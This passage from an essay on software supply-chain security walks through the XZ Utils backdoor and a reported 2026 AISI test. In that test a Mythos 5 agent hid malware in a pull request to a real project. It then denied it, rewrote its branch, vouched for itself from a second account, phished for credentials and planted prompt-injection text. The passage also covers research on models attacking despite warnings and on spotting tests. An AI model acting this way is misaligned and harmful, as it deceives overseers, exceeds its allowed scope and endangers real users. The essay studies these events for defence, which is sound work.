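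The paper proves a similar result for a simple type of neural network, under a different assumption, but not for large language models. This means no efficient test can find every backdoor, though many real ones may still be easy to find. Users can weaken some backdoors without finding them, for example by averaging the model's answers over many copies of an input, each with different random noise added. This averaging works only if the trigger is a small change to the input.

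The second method also undermines proofs of training, because the company follows the training procedure exactly and cheats only when it draws the random numbers. If the company could choose those numbers, the backdoored model would still have a valid proof. To prevent this, the customer would have to supply them or generate them jointly with the company. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer commits to the initial weights and the random seed before training, so an auditor would also need evidence that the developer hadn't chosen them to plant a backdoor.

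## Malicious changes from authorised or trusted contributors

A company can plant a backdoor through its choice of random numbers while following the rest of the training procedure exactly. A contributor of ordinary code can also obey every project rule and still do harm. This contributor (attacker 5) has genuine keys, signatures and approvals, so the project can defend itself only by judging the code. In 2024 XZ Utils published a backdoor that went unnoticed for five weeks. In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malware into a small open-source project, and people caught it.

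### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

XZ Utils compresses files, and many Linux programs use its library, liblzma. Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils for years as an unpaid hobby when someone using the name Jia Tan began to help. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the attack that followed.

Jia Tan sent a harmless patch in October 2021 and more useful ones over the following months. In spring 2022 two strangers, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", began complaining on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over to a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had limited resources and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Many of the email addresses behind such complaints have never appeared anywhere else, even in leaked data, so Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to pressure Collin.

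By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could merge commits directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. That June another unknown person, "Hans Jansen", sent patches that let the library choose a faster version of a function when it starts. Collin accepted the patches, which looked like an ordinary speed improvement, much like Ana's fix. In February 2024, 28 months after their first patch, Jia Tan added the backdoor, which used Jansen's mechanism to take control.

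### A backdoor in two parts

Jia Tan committed one part of the XZ Utils backdoor to the repository and put the other only in the release archive, the packed source code that Linux distributions download and build.

Two binary files added to a folder of test data in the xz repository looked like sample compressed files but contained most of the malicious code. According to the folder's long-standing notes, many such files were made by hand and had no readable source, so a reviewer had little reason to question them. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, points out that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new files.

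The next day Jia Tan published the version 5.6.0 archive with an altered build script that was not in the repository. When someone built a Debian or RPM package from the archive on a typical 64-bit Linux system, the script extracted the code from the test files and added it to liblzma. On some distributions, including Debian and Fedora, the program that accepts remote logins loads liblzma, so the attacker could run commands on affected machines without logging in.

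Andres Freund, a developer using a test version of Debian, noticed that remote logins needed an unusual amount of processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, also reported errors in liblzma. Jia Tan had already published a fake fix for these errors, then quietly replaced the malicious files to remove the real cause. Freund first suspected Debian's package, but traced the code to the project's archives and announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024. Most distributions had not yet added the new version to their stable releases.

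### The checks that XZ Utils would have passed

Freund found the backdoor because it was slow, not because a signature or hash was wrong. The table shows what would probably have happened if the project and its users had applied the checks from earlier sections.

| Check | Result for version 5.6.0 |
|---|---|
| A maintainer's key signed each commit | Accepts, because Jia Tan was a maintainer |
| Nobody force-pushed the main branch | Accepts, because Jia Tan added ordinary commits |
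| A maintainer signed the archive | Accepts |
| The archive matches a pinned hash | Accepts, because everyone received the same file |
| Two maintainers approved the change | Depends on whether Collin would have questioned the test files |
| A trusted service built the archive from the repository | Rejects, because the altered script came from elsewhere |
| The archive matches the repository | Rejects, but also rejects earlier honest archives |

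Collin confirms on his page about the backdoor that Jia Tan created and signed the malicious archives. He reports finding no force pushes to the main branches. A proof that liblzma compresses and restores files correctly could also have been valid, because the backdoor targeted logins and did not affect compression.

The check in the last row rejects legitimate archives because release archives usually include generated scripts that the repository lacks. Between 28 and 30 March, Arch Linux and the operating system Haiku switched from building XZ Utils from the release archive to building it from the repository's files. The malicious test files did nothing without the script that was in the archive.

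Jia Tan could also have put the script in the repository, and the official build would then have included it. But anyone reading the source could have seen it there, which the attacker evidently wanted to avoid.

Even a trusted colleague can miss a malicious change in review. Four days after releasing version 5.6.0, Jia Tan made a change with a typo that disabled one of the program's security features. The commit lists Collin as the committer. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the typo, but can't rule out that Jia Tan forged Collin's name. If Collin had signed all his commits, investigators could have determined whether this one was his.

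### An AI agent that vouched for its own code

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack by giving an agent a task in a simulated computer network, such as finding protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which agents also acted against real people.

AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking, so the agents had more freedom than the versions the public can use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, and the other figures come from AISI or follow from its totals:

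| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single line of activity. The Hacker News therefore warns against using the last column to compare the models, especially because AISI has not established that it tested them under the same conditions.

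In the most serious case, the agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by infecting myNetwork, a real network-scanning program unrelated to the test. It opened a pull request that combined a working bug fix with hidden malware. If the maintainer had merged the request, the malware could have infected the computers of the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded the program.

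Sinan Can Demir, a University of Texas at Dallas student who wanted to help with open-source projects, spotted the malware and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied it, rewrote its branch to remove the evidence and, from a second account, claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. In a Reuters interview published by Carrier Management (2026), Demir said these replies "made me second-guess" the finding. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Demir then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request.

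AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It saw only a few events, under unusual conditions, and can't tell how often agents would do this elsewhere. In some runs AISI had given the agent the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible within the permitted scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs with the right instructions. AISI doesn't know when, if ever, the agent understood that the people were real. It concludes that the margin was sometimes narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

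### Would clearer instructions have stopped it?

AISI had not told the agent to avoid deceiving people or misusing its internet access. Schneier read the published instructions and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes without breaking any stated rule. Similarly, a malicious loading function can satisfy an incomplete specification.

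Later experiments suggest that closing the loopholes helps, but not reliably. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment before the agent sent its malicious code, using simulated internet responses. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the agent's notes on its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was real and was not involved in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although it usually answered correctly when asked directly whether this would harm a real person. When the notes also told it explicitly not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

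Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking tasks to see whether other models behave this way. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models tried this in at most 8% of runs, and two of them never did.

Some of these rates may be misleading. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models rarely attacked, but they often suspected that someone was testing whether they behave as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether those models are safer or just better at recognising a test.

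### What signing would have changed in July

A rule requiring signed commits would hardly have hindered the agent. It invented new identities instead of impersonating known developers, and anyone with a new GitHub account can create a key, upload it and get a "Verified" badge.

Signatures could have made the agent's excuses less convincing. After Demir's warning, it replaced the malicious code and claimed it had left the code in by accident after private testing. If it had signed its commits, anyone who had kept a copy of the first version could have proved that the same key signed both versions, but not what the agent intended.

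The maintainer's control over merging mattered more. Because the agent couldn't merge its own pull request, it had to persuade someone who could. It also sent deceptive emails to try to steal GitHub credentials that would have let it act as a maintainer (attacker 2). An approval threshold would not have counted the second account's approval, because its key was not on the list. But the account could still influence the person whose approval did count, which a policy can't prevent.

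### Whose key signs an agent's commits

The July agent hid what it was. When a project uses AI agents openly, a signature can help show which commits they made, depending on where the agent runs:

| How the commit is made | Usual author | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana writes it | Ana | Ana's |
| An agent on Ana's laptop writes it | Ana | Ana's, if her laptop signs automatically |
| GitHub's Copilot cloud agent writes it for Ana | Copilot, with Ana as co-author | Presumably GitHub's |

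In the second row, the agent's commits look the same as Ana's, and the agent has whatever permissions the project's policy gives her key. If the agent had its own key, Ben could restrict that key to certain folders and revoke it without locking Ana out.

In March 2026, GitHub's Copilot agent began including a link in each commit message to the record of its work, which reviewers can use to find out why it made a change (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). In April, it began signing every commit. Until then, projects that required signed commits couldn't use it (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026).

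A missing signature is more informative when the contributor signs consistently. Few human developers sign every commit, so little can be inferred when one of their commits is unsigned, but an unsigned commit in Copilot's name is suspicious if it dates from after Copilot began signing consistently.

The record of the agent's work is less reliable evidence of good intentions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the monitoring system would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A person reading such a record could make the same mistake.

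Outsiders may also try to give an agent instructions. In July the Mythos 5 agent hid text in a public bug report to manipulate the maintainer's AI coding assistant. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes a partial defence, in which Copilot changes a pull request only when someone with write access mentions it in a comment. This stops outsiders from giving it instructions in comments, but text in a file it reads for a legitimate task may still influence it.

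### Approving code that nobody has read

Suppose Ana asks Copilot to speed up the loading function and Ben approves the result without reading it. The commit has a valid signature, names Ana as the requester and links to a full record. Ben's approval is also genuine, but nobody has checked the code. The company Tenki warns that people read "Verified" on an agent's commit as "vetted".

Agents can also weaken a rule that two people must agree to a change. If Ana has an agent write the code and then approves it herself, the record shows two names, but only one person was involved. Ben could prevent this by treating whoever gave the agent its task as an author, so that someone else has to approve the change. He should also be wary of accepting an AI reviewer's signature as the second approval, because two copies of the same model may overlook the same flaw.

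The Linux kernel project makes a person answerable for every change. Contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code by adding a "Signed-off-by" line, which is plain text and not a cryptographic signature. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote, add their own line and take full responsibility. Under the documentation for version 7.0, contributions should also include an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and the model version.

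These rules depend on contributors' honesty. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who promised to write them down, made no commitment to enforce them. A contributor can leave out the "Assisted-by" line or sign off on code without reading it, and maintainers may never know. The contributor is still responsible if the code turns out to be harmful, even if an AI wrote it.

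### How many flaws reviewers catch

AI reviewers can find flaws that people miss. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a system at the design-software company Figma in which AI agents review every pull request. Figma tested it on 66 real security flaws that human reviewers and automatic scanners had missed. Outside researchers had reported 46 of them through the HackerOne service, and Figma had found the other 20 through incidents and audits. The agents caught 50 of the 66 (75.8%). Figma uses two agents, Claude Code and Codex, because each finds bugs that the other misses.

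Figma chose flaws that people had already missed, so the result doesn't show that AI reviewers are better than people in general. The flaws were also apparently ordinary mistakes. Someone who plants a flaw can try to make it look harmless, and can test the code with the same commercial agents before submitting it, changing it until none of them flags it. The detection rate for planted flaws may therefore be considerably lower.

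False alarms are another difficulty. At first, only 15% of the Figma system's warnings were correct. Staff labelled the false alarms from eight weeks of pull requests, and the improved system reached 80%. That level is harder to reach when a tool looks for malicious changes, because they are much rarer than bugs. If one pull request in 5,000 is malicious and the tool wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, Ben will get about 50 false alarms for every real attack.

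The July incident shows the value of combining methods. Demir became suspicious when he read the code, but the agent's arguments made him doubt himself. Running the code in isolation gave him evidence that didn't depend on who argued better. This would not always work, because malicious code can stay inactive during a test. The XZ backdoor did nothing unless several conditions were met.

### Fewer attackers and a trail to follow

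Defenders of signing can reply that it is useful even if it doesn't detect malicious code. Together with a policy, it limits who can get code into a project, and it leaves a record that investigators can use afterwards.

Limiting access matters because review is imperfect. Suppose reviewers catch three out of four malicious pull requests. An attacker with one attempt has a 25% chance of success. An attacker who can open a new account after each failure and try five times has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.75⁵), if the attempts are independent. Signing alone doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can easily generate new keys. Merge rights are much harder to replace. Jia Tan took 14 months to get them and lost them once the backdoor became public.

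Even simple barriers stop some attacks. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in the simulated tasks, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an email or GitHub account. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the model might therefore attack more often where the obstacles are smaller.

Signatures also helped with the cleanup after the XZ attack. On the day of Freund's announcement, Liguori (2024) advised people not to trust even the project's older archives, because the attacker had a signing key and could have altered them. But Jia Tan and Collin had signed with separate keys, so Collin could state that he had made every archive carrying his signature. Users could then tell which releases the attacker had not produced. They could not have done so if the two maintainers had shared a key.

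The repository's history gave investigators a list of Jia Tan's work to re-examine. Collin found that removing the malicious files would have meant dropping eight commits. He left them in the history because they were harmless without the altered script. Delalande (2024) also asked for extra scrutiny of recent Linux kernel patches that involved Jia Tan. Collin published clean releases and notes on his review two months after the discovery.

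But the trail led only to an invented identity. *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024) looked for more clues in the commits' time zones. Of 690 author dates, 676 had the same time zone and 14 had one of two others. In one case, two dates an hour and a half apart had time zones five hours apart, so Colomar suspected that several people used the account. He also speculated about which country they worked for. The time zones are weak evidence, because an attacker can fake them as easily as a commit's date.

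Such a trail does little to deter an anonymous attacker, and an AI agent whose account is blocked may just open another, as the July agent considered doing after Demir exposed it. A deterrent therefore has to affect the people who run the agent. GitHub's co-author line and the kernel's sign-off rule identify a responsible person, but the July agent's accounts did not. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI. AISI only discovered that its own test was responsible because its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its network.
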